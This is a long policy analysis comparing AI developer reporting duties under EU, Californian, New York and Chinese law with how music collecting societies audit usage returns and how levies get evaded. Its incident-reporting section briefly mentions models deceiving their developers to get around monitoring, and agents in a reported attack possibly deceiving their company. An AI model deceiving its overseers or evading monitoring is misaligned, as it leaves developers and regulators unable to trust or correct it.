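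The provider publishes a shorter summary of its training data, following a Commission template. The summary describes the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and user data the provider used, and lists the most heavily scraped domains. The provider must also disclose whether it used synthetic data and which commercially available models generated it. This last disclosure is the closest current law comes to requiring providers to report a model's lineage.

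Developers report the amount of data in the template only in broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. At 20 cents per million tokens of training data, a developer in that band could owe between $200 and $2 million. A levy on data would need the exact count, which the developer already has to record in its technical documentation. Older models are also slow to appear because those on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

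A separate California law requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians to post documentation about their training data online. They must state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material, which a collecting society would also want to know. The law has no compute threshold, so it would cover Model B. However, it doesn't require developers to file the documentation with an official who checks it.

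New York doesn't require developers to report anything about data, and its legislators dropped a provision on model lineage. The version of RAISE they first passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That version also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The final Act doesn't mention distillation and uses a revenue test instead of the spending test. These changes brought New York into line with California but removed a reason for officials to examine training costs.

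China's filing system covers services offered to the public. Under rules from 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion has to file its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Measures from 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services that could influence public opinion and added a security assessment. In practice, officials expect companies to file before launch.

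If regulators inspect a generative service, its provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how workers labelled it. An app that uses a model from an already-filed service must display that model's name and filing number, so users and officials can see which model the app depends on. However, the rules set no compute threshold, and the 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The assessment focuses on whether a service produces prohibited content, so regulators may learn little from a filing about a model's ability to hack.

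### Tests, safeguards, internal use and incidents

The two American states require more of the information a levy return would leave out. Under both laws, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies one. The report need only list basic items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use.

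*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that neither state requires any particular test. Regulators will get results from whatever tests each company chose to run, which makes it hard to compare companies. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, provided they keep the full text for five years.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. These summaries describe what could go wrong with models the public has never seen, which is information few levy designs would collect. But they are required only if the developer has made an assessment, and the laws do not require them to include a list of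 internal models.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states it has 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test the developer designed to provoke it.

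Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack could depend on that last category. If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour amounted to deceiving the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk, which a lawyer could argue either way. The model would also have had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Sam McCandlish's remarks suggest that it was not.

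In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code. The Commission's AI Office has been receiving information from them since 2025.

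The AI Office also has much stronger powers to check what it receives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective steps (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office for now prefers to raise concerns with providers in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers.

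That may partly reflect a shortage of staff. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A levy return sent to an understaffed office would make little difference unless someone else had already audited it.

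### New York's register and assessment

The RAISE Act comes closest to a charge tied to a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, section 1428 will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs.

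The statement covers the company, not its models. As set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three points of contact for questions from government.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. The statement does not have to mention compute, data, lineage or the names of models.

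A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or there is a "material change" in the information. Since that information is corporate, a new office would probably require an update, but a training run ten times larger than any before it would not. The regulator will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details or what they have built.

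The charge also differs from a levy. Section 1428 requires the Department of Financial Services (DFS), New York's financial regulator, to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the Act. If *C* is that cost and *w* is the weight given to each developer, developer *i* pays

*Aᵢ* = *C* × *wᵢ* / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*).

The Act doesn't specify the weights. If administration costs $12 million and six developers have equal weights, each pays $2 million. One of them could double its training compute the next year and still pay $2 million, because the regulator's budget determines the total. If the six had started with equal compute and the weights were proportional to compute, that developer would pay about $3.4 million and the others about $1.7 million each. The regulator would then need an accurate compute figure from all six, which section 1428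 doesn't require them to report.

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) has long raised money this way. It says assessments on the companies it regulates pay for the whole department, which takes nothing from the state's general fund. DFS bills virtual-currency companies quarterly based on estimates and corrects the total at the end of the year, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. New York might adopt a similar routine for AI developers. A country with a training levy could also fund safety oversight through separate assessments on developers, so that the cost doesn't come out of creators' royalties.

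The penalties for breaking section 1428 are small. After notice and a hearing, the regulator can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also demand an amount equal to any assessments owed, but it can't impose a daily penalty for late payment. A full year's fines come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register, though Gluck thinks the daily fine strengthens the incentive to comply. A developer's lawyers will probably worry more about the ban on working without a current statement.

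The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the full Act, lets the attorney general seek heavier penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply only to large developers, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report incidents, or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A well-funded startup that trained a frontier model but had little revenue would have to report incidents but not register, and the Act provides no penalty if it failed to report them.

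DFS opened registration on 10 November 2026 through its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later and was still hiring for it. DIGIT had gained its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). An office of that size can run a company register but would struggle to audit training logs.

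The law may allow a more ambitious register. Section 1428 lets DIGIT prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and requires companies to supply "all the information required by the office". Section 1429 also lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could plausibly use these provisions to ask for a list of training runs with their compute, data and parent models, without a new statute. Developers might object that the legislature meant only the corporate details it listed. Even if DIGIT could require the list, the Act gives it no express power to inspect a company's computers or records to check the answers.

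Federal law could override the state rules. Eight days before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that he considers burdensome, Alston & Bird notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, so the duties in both states stand. RAISE allows DIGIT to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting if the developer sends New York a copy of each report. It has no such provision for the disclosure statement, so the register would continue unless Congress overrode it.

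### What a levy return could add

A levy return could add most to existing reporting on training runs, compute, data and model lineage. Developers already have to keep much of this information for the EU, but American regulators do not receive it.

| Item | EU AI Act | California | New York | China | Could a levy return fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | In notices and documentation | In published reports | Register of large developers, with owners and contacts | In filings | Partly: it could add companies below the current thresholds |
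| Planned runs | Notice if the provider expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No | Yes, if it falls due before training |
| Finished runs | For models on the market | Report on release | Report on release | Filing for public services | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Training compute | Estimate in notice; figure in documentation | Threshold only | Threshold only | No | Yes |
| Training data | Public summary; details on request | Public documentation | No | Details on inspection | Yes |
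| Lineage | Partial, through documentation and synthetic-data questions | No | No | Apps name the filed model they use | Yes, if the form asks for parent models and teachers |
| Capability tests | Required for systemic-risk models | Summaries from large developers | Summaries from large developers | Mainly tests for prohibited content | Only if capability affects the charge |
| Safeguards | Required for systemic-risk models | Published framework | Published framework | Security assessment | No |
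| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act | Summaries of risk assessments, normally quarterly | Summaries of risk assessments, normally quarterly | No | Partly: it could show that a model exists and how much output it produces |
| Incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Reports of illegal content | No |

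## How collecting societies collect usage reports and audit them

A regulator could learn a lot about compute, data and lineage from a levy return if the figures were accurate. Collecting societies face the same problem with music. They can't see into a streaming company's servers, so they ask the company to report what it played, check the reports from their own offices, and occasionally send in an accountant.

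The United States is a useful case because its law sets the terms of the audit instead of leaving them to private contracts. Two non-profits work under these rules. SoundExchange collects royalties on sound recordings from satellite and internet radio, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects royalties on the underlying songs from streaming and download services such as Spotify and Apple Music. Both administer statutory licences, so a copyright owner who suspects a service of underpaying can't withdraw permission.

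### Licence terms and the usage return

The formula in a licence determines which records the payer has to keep. Sirius XM, the satellite radio company, owes 15.5% of its gross revenue for 2018 to 2027, as SoundExchange (2023) explained in a legal complaint against it. Internet radio services instead pay each time someone hears a recording. In 2023 the rate was 0.30 cents for subscribers and 0.24 cents on services without subscriptions. The formulas differ partly because satellite broadcasters have historically had no way to count how many people hear a song, whereas internet services can.

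U.S. Copyright Office rules require companies that stream under the MLC's blanket licence, which covers every song, to send the MLC a return within 45 days of the end of each month. An annual return follows within six months of the end of the company's financial year. It gives the number of plays or downloads for each recording and, where the royalty formula uses them, the service's revenue, content costs and subscriber numbers. If a training levy used the same monthly timetable, the collector would learn of a new run within about 11 weeks of its start, much sooner than from an annual return.

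An officer of the company signs each monthly return. The officer can either certify that everything in it is true to the best of their knowledge, or vouch for the underlying data and rely on an outside accountant who examined the company's reporting process during the past year. The annual return always needs an accountant's certificate.

European law is looser. Article 17 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014) requires users to give a collecting society the "relevant information at their disposal" that it needs to collect and distribute the money. An AI developer that never recorded which books came in with a web crawl could argue that it has no such information at its disposal, unless its licence or national law obliges it to keep a list. The directive's preamble lists "auditing of users" as part of a society's work, but Article 17 gives societies no right to inspect users'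 records. A European society must get that right from its contracts or from national law.

A large music service that licenses songs directly from publishers owes the MLC no royalties for them. *Title 17* of the U.S. Code still requires the service to notify the MLC, file monthly usage reports and pay a share of the MLC's running costs. If it doesn't, the MLC can sue, and the court will normally award three times the unpaid share. In March 2026, four companies were in this position and 63 had the blanket licence, according to the MLC's *Annual Report 2025*. A similar rule would close a gap in many levy designs by requiring returns from developers that had licensed all their training data directly.

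### Desk checks

When a monthly return arrives, the MLC tries to identify the song in each recording and the song's owners. For 2025, it initially matched 84.5% of royalties by value. It reran the data as owners registered more songs, and by March 2026 the share had risen to 88.6%. The companies that file these returns know exactly which recordings they played. A developer that trained on scraped web pages would often have no title or author to report, so a collector would probably match far less.

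The MLC also recalculates what the service owes and checks any deductions for songs that the service says it licensed directly. The U.S. Copyright Office's rules let it show a publisher which uses the service has attributed to a direct licence with that publisher. This check takes little work and is effective, because a publisher that never signed such a licence will complain. It would suit the Southampton proposal, which exempts directly licensed works from the levy. It wouldn't work for compute, because no outsider has a matching record of a developer's training run, except perhaps the company that rented out the chips.

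If a figure looks odd, the MLC's staff ask the service about it, and they send formal requests for information every quarter. A service that misses a return or a payment, or files a seriously deficient return when it had the right data, is in default. It has 60 days after written notice to fix this before it loses its licence. In 2025, 11 services received default notices and corrected the problem, which in most cases was a missed royalty payment. Two others lost their licences, Napster for failing to pay royalties and Music Health for failing to file returns and contribute to the MLC's costs.

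The threat of losing a licence works because a service that carries on without one can be sued for infringement. The threat would be weaker against a developer in a country whose courts had decided that training needs no permission, so a levy there would need its own penalties.

This work takes a large organisation. The MLC, which is far larger than New York's new AI office, has more than 180 full-time and temporary employees and spent $43.9 million in 2025, about 4.7% of the $943.5 million in royalties it processed for that year. The services fund it through a separate assessment, not out of royalties.

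### Notice of audit and access to records

Desk checks can catch a return that contradicts itself or what a publisher knows, but to catch a service that consistently underreports its revenue, the collector needs to compare the return with the company's own records. The two American bodies have somewhat different powers to do so. SoundExchange's are in *Auditing payments and distributions*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

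| | SoundExchange | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| How often it can audit a company | Once a year | Once in any three calendar years |
| Years covered | Any of the previous three, each only once | Up to three full years before the audit, each only once |
| Deadline for officials to publish the notice | 30 days | 45 days |
| What the auditor examines | Books and records, including underlying paperwork | Books, records and data |
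| Overpayments | No refund or offset unless both sides agree | Credit to the payer |
| Cost of the audit | SoundExchange pays, unless the net underpayment is 10% or more | The MLC pays, unless the underpayment is 10% or more |

An audit begins with a notice to the company and to the government, which publishes it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Audit Notices Under the Music Modernization Act* lists the 49 services, including Spotify, Apple and Amazon, that the MLC notified on 10 January 2024. The MLC's *DSP Audits* explains that it gave notice to preserve its right to audit the years 2021 to 2023. If it had waited until 2025, the three-year limit would have prevented it from auditing 2021. A notice therefore doesn't mean that accountants will soon examine the company's records.

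Three smaller services received audit notices in December 2025, covering 2022 to 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notice of Intent To Audit* (2026). One of them, Music Health, lost its licence the same year. SoundExchange's *Notice of Intent to Audit Music Choice* (2025), also from December, covers the same three years.

The auditor must be independent. For the MLC this means a certified public accountant with experience of music royalty audits. SoundExchange's auditor may not be paid a share of what the audit recovers (a contingency fee), which would give the auditor a reason to find shortfalls. The notice must name the auditor. For example, SoundExchange's *Notice of Intent to Audit SiriusXM for CY 2022, 2023 and 2024* names Cable Audit Associates.

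The auditor compares the returns with the general ledger, contracts and sales records. The MLC's auditor can also ask for data, which would include the server logs a streaming service uses to count plays. If another company holds relevant records, the service must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to provide access to them. For AI, the equivalent would be a cloud provider's bills and usage records. These would be especially useful to an auditor because the developer didn't write them, and a training levy law might do better to require the cloud provider to produce them than to rely on the developer's efforts to provide access.

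SoundExchange's licensees must keep royalty records for at least the previous three calendar years, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. The retention period matches the audit period, so the records may no longer exist if an audit starts late. A safety regulator might need training records for longer, since a flaw in an old model can pass to the models built from it.

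Confidentiality rules limit who can see what the auditor finds. One version of the rules for companies that supply background music to businesses (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) lets an auditor see a company's confidential information only under a confidentiality agreement. SoundExchange's board and committee members, who may work for record companies, can see only the monthly statements of account that come with payments. Developers would probably demand at least as much protection before sharing their training logs.

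Collecting societies and streaming services can disagree about which payments an audit covers. In 2022 the MLC asked the Copyright Office to specify that an audit covers the records behind payments the MLC received during the audit period. The Digital Licensee Coordinator (2022), which represents the streaming services, said this would broaden the audits that the law permits. Suppose a service pays in 2024 for songs it streamed in 2021. An audit of 2024 would cover that payment if the date of receipt counts, but not if the date of streaming does. A training run that starts in November and ends in February would raise the same question, so a levy law should specify which date counts.

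### From draft finding to dispute

Before finishing the report, the auditor shows the company a draft so the company can correct factual errors. SoundExchange's auditor can skip this step if they reasonably suspect fraud and showing the draft would harm the investigation. The final report must record whether the company's staff cooperated. Neither set of rules gives the auditor a deadline.

The auditor's report goes to the collecting body. The law requires officials to publish the notice of an audit but doesn't require anyone to publish the result, so outsiders can learn which companies a society has chosen to audit but usually not what the auditors found. When the MLC reported in June 2026 on its compliance work for the previous year, it described rejected applications, defaults and terminations but no audit findings, almost two and a half years after its first 49 audit notices.

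Findings tend to become public when the two sides go to court. Adeptus Partners, an accounting firm, audited Sirius XM's 2018 payments for SoundExchange and finished in September 2022. It found that Sirius XM had underpaid by millions of dollars, according to SoundExchange's complaint. The regulation requires a company to pay any underpayment the auditor finds, but Sirius XM refused, and SoundExchange sued in August 2023. The suit also covered a dispute worth more than $150 million over how Sirius XM divided its revenue between satellite and internet radio. Sirius XM called its method "rigorous, tested and fair", according to Music Business Worldwide's *SiriusXM responds to SoundExchange lawsuit over alleged $150m in unpaid royalties*.

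According to Radio Ink's *SiriusXM*, Sirius XM then asked the court to declare the audit invalid, arguing that Adeptus wasn't independent because it also did consulting work for SoundExchange. A levy law could prevent this argument by having a public body choose the auditor, or by barring firms that do other work for the collector.

In August 2025 the court dismissed the case, finding that SoundExchange had no authority to sue under the Copyright Act, and SoundExchange appealed the following month (Media Confidential, 2025). Nearly seven years after the end of 2018, the audit had produced a finding but no order to pay. The MLC is in a stronger position because its statute provides for lawsuits based on audits, and prevents a service from arguing that a claim is too old if the suit begins within six years of the start of the audit.

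So few results are published that it's hard to judge how much these audits recover. Large corrections can also have innocent causes. Streaming services underpaid by $419.2 million for 2021 and 2022, according to Billboard's *Songwriters & Publishers Due Nearly $400M After Final Streaming Royalty Rate Determination*. They had used old rates because the official rates for those years were not final until August 2023, so the shortfall did not come from misreported plays and no audit was needed to find it.

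### A worked audit

Suppose the developer that sells Model B owes 2% of its AI revenue. Over three years it declares revenue of $400 million, $500 million and $650 million, so it pays $31 million on a total of $1.55 billion.

The auditor compares these returns with the ledger and finds two mistakes. In the first year the developer included $50 million from a product that doesn't use AI, and so overpaid by $1 million. In the second and third years it left out $60 million and $140 million that it earned by adding the model to an office suite, and so underpaid by $1.2 million and $2.8 million. The audit costs $400,000.

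The developer should have paid $34 million in all, so it is $3 million short. What it now has to pay depends on the audit rules:

| | SoundExchange's rules | The MLC's rules, if "underpayment" means the amount before credits |
|---|---|---|
| Underpayment | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Credit for the overpayment | None | $1.0 million |
| Underpayment for the 10% test, as a share of the $31 million paid | 9.7% (net) | 12.9% |
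| Who pays for the audit | The collecting body | The developer |
| Developer's bill before interest | $4.0 million | $3.4 million |

The developer would also owe interest under SoundExchange's rules. At an assumed simple rate of 6% a year, the interest would be $792,000 if the two shortfalls had been outstanding for four and three years respectively.

Under SoundExchange's rules, who pays for the audit depends on the net underpayment, but the word "net" is a recent addition. The version in FindLaw's *Auditing payments and distributions*, last updated in January 2025, refers only to "an underpayment of 10% or more", much as the MLC's statute still does. Both sets of rules also leave open whether to measure the 10% against what the company paid or what it should have paid. If this developer's net shortfall had been $3.2 million, that would have been 10.3% of what it paid but 9.4% of what it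 should have paid. A levy law can specify in one sentence whether the underpayment is net and which amount the 10% is measured against.

The auditor has done the job properly and corrected the revenue figure by about 10%. But the audit has not revealed Models A and C, which earned nothing, even though the bills for the chips that trained them were probably in the same ledger.

### What the auditor certifies

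Under both sets of American rules, a royalty auditor determines whether the payments were accurate, mostly by checking the company's returns against its records. If the sales system shows $700 million and the return shows $650 million, something is wrong. If both show $650 million, the return agrees with the records, but the records may still be incomplete.

Auditors can estimate the error rate in a usage log by sampling its entries, but they can't detect unlogged use that way. An auditor who draws 400 entries at random and finds errors in 12 can estimate that about 3% of the log is wrong, give or take 1.7 percentage points. To find a server that never wrote to the log, the auditor has to start from something outside the company's usage records, such as an electricity bill or a customer's receipt, and check whether the corresponding use appears in those records.

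The accountant who certifies a service's annual return to the MLC gives a broader opinion, that the return fairly presents the service's use of music "in all material respects". If a service has so much data that certifying the return itself would be impracticable, the accountant can instead certify that the process for producing returns generates accurate ones and that the company's internal controls worked during the year. This examination can proceed "on a test basis", which means checking a selection of the evidence. The exception is sensible, but under it the services with the most data, which are likely to be among those that pay the most, may get the least direct check.

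An accountant auditing a training levy would have to check training runs and datasets in very different ways. Even a large developer might do only a few hundred substantial training runs a year, so the accountant could check each one on a list. The datasets contain trillions of tokens, so the accountant would almost certainly have to certify the process rather than the data itself. Even if the accountant certified both, the developer could still have kept a run off the list.

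### When nobody can log the use

Home copying leaves no log that a collecting society could ask for, so where a levy covers it, societies rely on importers' declarations. Under section 54e of the German Copyright Act, a commercial importer has until the tenth day of each month to report the type and number of devices and storage media it brought in the month before. If the report is missing, incomplete or wrong, the society can demand double the normal rate.

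Phones and memory cards are physical goods, so the society can check an importer's declaration against trade statistics, or buy a phone in a shop and ask who imported it. Royalty auditors often lack outside records like these. Advanced chips are physical goods too, so a levy's administrator could use the same method and ask chip sellers and data centres to declare what they supply, although a count of chips would not show what anyone trained on them.

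Societies and officials in Germany and France rely on surveys of what people copy and store to set the rates and divide the money. A survey can give a reasonable average for the whole population, but it can't show what any one person did, and it measures rare kinds of copying poorly because few people in the sample will have done them.

Sampling over time has a similar weakness. American rules have let the smallest internet broadcasters report two weeks of music in each quarter instead of all thirteen. If the two weeks are chosen at random, a song that a station played in only one week of the quarter has a 2 in 13 chance (about 15%) of appearing in the report. When it does appear, scaling up the sample credits it with six and a half times its actual plays. Over thousands of songs and stations these errors roughly cancel out, so the sample is good enough for paying royalties. It would be useless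 for a safety regulator, because the reinforcement learning that turned Model A into Model C might take only a week, and a two-week sample would probably miss it.

Even a complete log may measure the wrong thing. The text on CustomsMobile defines "play frequency", which appears in some of the reports that services file with SoundExchange, as the number of times a service transmitted a recording, regardless of how many people were listening. This count is simple to audit because a playlist is enough to check it, but it is a poor guide to the size of the audience.

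A flat tariff collects the least information. A café typically pays for background music according to its floor area or number of seats, and does not report which songs it plays. The society can check the payment by measuring the floor or counting the seats, but it has to estimate what the café played, usually from radio playlists or a survey. A fixed annual fee for each AI developer would be just as easy to collect. The return would need only the developer's name and address, much like the disclosure statement in New York.

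### Reporting in the first AI licences

Voluntary licences for AI are recent, and their pricing gives a fair idea of what developers will have to report. In September 2024 GEMA, the German music society, proposed a licence that would charge providers of music generators 30% of their net income from the service. It also wants songwriters to share in the money from later uses of the generated music, such as background music in shops. Compute wouldn't affect the payment, so an auditor would check the provider's income and which costs it had deducted. Net income is harder to audit than gross revenue because the provider and the society may disagree about any deduction.

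The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines, announced a training licence for generative AI in April 2025, developed with the bodies that represent British authors and publishers. The CLA has long surveyed a sample of the schools and companies it licenses to work out whose pages people copied. Sampling works well for thousands of similar schools but would work poorly for AI, because there are only a few large developers and each may use a very different dataset. The CLA would need a full report from every one of them.

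STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, launched its licence in September 2025 and went furthest in tracing use. It requires licensees to use outside attribution software, initially from the company Sureel, which estimates how much individual songs influenced each piece of generated music. This gives STIM a record that the developer didn't compile, and STIM presents it as a way to audit revenue as it arises. But the record begins only once a model is producing music, and its accuracy depends on the software's estimate of influence, which is much harder to verify than a count of plays. An accountant could confirm that a payment matched the software's output, but not that the software had credited the right song.

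## How licences and levies have been evaded or underpaid

A royalty audit works best when the payer has filed a return and both sides agree on what the charge covers. In much of the history of underpayment, one of these conditions was missing. Some sellers never filed anything. Others sold products that the law turned out not to cover, or filed full returns but argued that part of their income didn't count.

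A company evades a charge if it owes money and hides or ignores the debt. It avoids a charge if it arranges its business so that it owes less, which is lawful even when it defeats the purpose of the law. Two sides can also agree on the facts but disagree in good faith about what a term means. Few of the well-known disputes involve proven evasion, partly because many settle before a court rules. Successful concealment leaves no record, so the known cases probably understate how common it is.

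### Selling from another country

*A statutory compensation model for AI training* (Madera, 2025) proposes a levy on AI developers similar to private copying levies, which are charged to manufacturers, importers and distributors of blank media and copying devices. Twenty-five of the EU's 27 countries have private copying levies, but the rates and the products covered vary widely. Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, so a foreign shop that doesn't pay the levy can undercut a local one. If 50 discs cost €10 before a levy of 20 cents each, the local shop has to charge €20 to earn what the foreign shop earns at €10.

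Opus, a German company, sold blank media to Dutch consumers through Dutch-language websites. It paid no levy on these sales in either country, and its prices didn't include one. Under its terms of sale, the carrier that brought the discs from Germany acted on behalf of the customer. When the Dutch collecting society, Stichting de Thuiskopie, sued for the levy, Opus argued that the importer owed it under Dutch law, and that the importer was the customer. Two Dutch courts accepted this defence, even though the society could not practically collect a few euros from each of thousands of households.

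The EU Court of Justice disagreed in June 2011. It held that a country that allows private copying must make sure rightsholders actually receive compensation, even if the seller is based in another member state. If collecting from the buyers is impossible, national courts must interpret their law so that the society can collect from the seller. Until the ruling, Opus could reasonably argue that it was avoiding the levy lawfully.

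Austro-Mechana, an Austrian collecting society, sued Amazon for levies on blank media sold to Austrian customers from 2002 to 2004. It claimed about €1.86 million for six months of sales and asked the court to make Amazon produce its accounts for the rest of the period. Austro-Mechana knew that Amazon was selling discs in Austria but couldn't calculate the full amount owed without Amazon's figures.

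Amazon objected to the Austrian levy on three grounds: it applied to media that people might never use for private copying, half the proceeds went to social and cultural institutions instead of directly to rightsholders, and Amazon had already paid a levy in Germany on some of the same goods. The EU Court ruled in July 2013, nine years after the last sales. It allowed a general levy if buyers who don't owe it can get an effective refund, and it allowed the payments to institutions if rightsholders really benefit from them. Paying in Germany did not exempt Amazon from the Austrian levy, though it could ask for a refund in Germany. The Austrian courts then had to apply these tests to the facts.

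Both societies knew whom to sue because the shops were advertising to the public. A small seller on an online marketplace may go unnoticed. A society can estimate how many sellers it is missing by comparing its register with a separate sample of shops. Suppose 90 sellers have registered, and the society's staff place test orders with 40 online shops that they picked without consulting the register. If 30 of the 40 are registered, there are probably about 90 × 40 / 30 = 120 sellers in all, of which about 30 have not registered.

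This estimate is too low if unregistered shops are harder to find than registered ones. It also doesn't measure how much money is missing, since the 30 shops could be hobbyists or large exporters. Any national figure for unpaid levies depends on a similar inference, so it deserves less confidence than a figure from an audit.

### Using works after a licence ends, or without paying

Music Choice supplies music channels to cable television and background music to shops. Its licence from Global Music Rights (GMR), a private society for about 175 songwriters and their publishers, ended on 31 December 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Global Music Rights and Music Choice settle 95-song copyright case* reports that GMR sued in June 2026, alleging that Music Choice had kept playing GMR's songs after that date. The complaint listed 95 songs, including Bruce Springsteen's "Born to Run".

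American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, and the copyright owner doesn't have to prove any loss. GMR could have won up to $14.25 million without knowing how often Music Choice played the songs or what it earned from them. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms on 7 August, before Music Choice had responded to the complaint, so no judge decided whether it had infringed.

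If GMR's allegation was true, this was the simplest kind of evasion. GMR would not have needed an audit to find it, because GMR knew when the licence had ended and anyone with the right cable package could hear the songs. GMR has brought five such cases since October 2022, and none has gone to trial.

A licensee can also report its use accurately and then not pay, sometimes because it has run out of money. SoundExchange obtained an order for $9.7 million against the streaming service Slacker and its parent company, LiveOne, according to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundExchange slams judge’s ruling in SiriusXM case*. It also sued the internet radio company AccuRadio in July 2024, but several settlement conferences failed, and the case stopped when AccuRadio filed for bankruptcy.

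### Products outside the legal definition

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a levy on digital audio recorders and blank media. Manufacturers and importers owed 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, usually capped at $8, and 3% of the price of blank media. They also had to build in a system that stopped people from copying copies. Congress had digital tape recorders in mind and left out general-purpose computers.

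In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable MP3 player that cost about $200 and held about an hour of music. Owners copied their CDs onto a computer and transferred the files to the Rio. That October the Recording Industry Association of America sued to stop sales, arguing that the Rio was a digital audio recorder without the required copying controls. If it was, Diamond would also have owed the levy.

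Diamond's defence depended on the Act's definitions. The Act covered devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", a term that excluded objects that also stored computer programs. Hard drives store programs, so music on them didn't count. The Rio copied music only from a hard drive, so it wasn't a recorder under the Act.

A federal appeals court agreed in June 1999 that Diamond owed no levy on the Rio. The recording industry had warned that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a computer first. The court admitted that this might be true, but said the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond had sold the Rio openly, and the court found that it had broken no rule. Whether or not Diamond chose the design to avoid the levy, an audit of its books couldn't have found any levy due.

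The same definition later protected carmakers. In 2014 the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which distributes money from the levy, sued General Motors, Ford and some of their suppliers over car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive. The stereos did much the same job as the recorders Congress had wanted to charge for. But in January 2020 another federal appeals court ruled for the companies because the drives also contained programs. By then, millions of Americans stored music on their phones, which the Act didn't cover either.

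Cloud storage has raised a similar problem in Europe, where many levies apply to physical media. A family that once burned its music onto discs can now upload it to a server in another country. Austro-Mechana sued Strato, a German company that offers online storage to Austrian customers, for a levy on that storage. Strato replied that it rented out space and didn't sell storage media. It also argued that the levy had already been paid on its servers in Germany, and that its Austrian customers had paid one when they bought the devices they used for uploading.

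In March 2022 the EU Court held that a private copy in the cloud is still a private copy, so rightsholders are entitled to compensation for it. But EU law lets a country leave a cloud company like Strato out of its levy if other charges, such as a levy on phones and tablets, bring in enough compensation. Each government has to check whether the levies it does collect still cover the copying people do.

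### Moving revenue out of the royalty base

The largest recent disputes concern companies that filed returns but counted less of their revenue than the collecting society expected. In November 2023, Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its US Premium plan without changing the $10.99 price. In March 2024, it began reporting the plan as a bundle. Federal rules let a service that sells music as part of a bundle attribute some of the price to the other product before it calculates songwriters' royalties.

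If *P* is the price of the bundle, *m* the price of the music alone and *a* the price of the audiobooks alone, the amount that counts as music revenue is roughly

*P* × *m* / (*m* + *a*).

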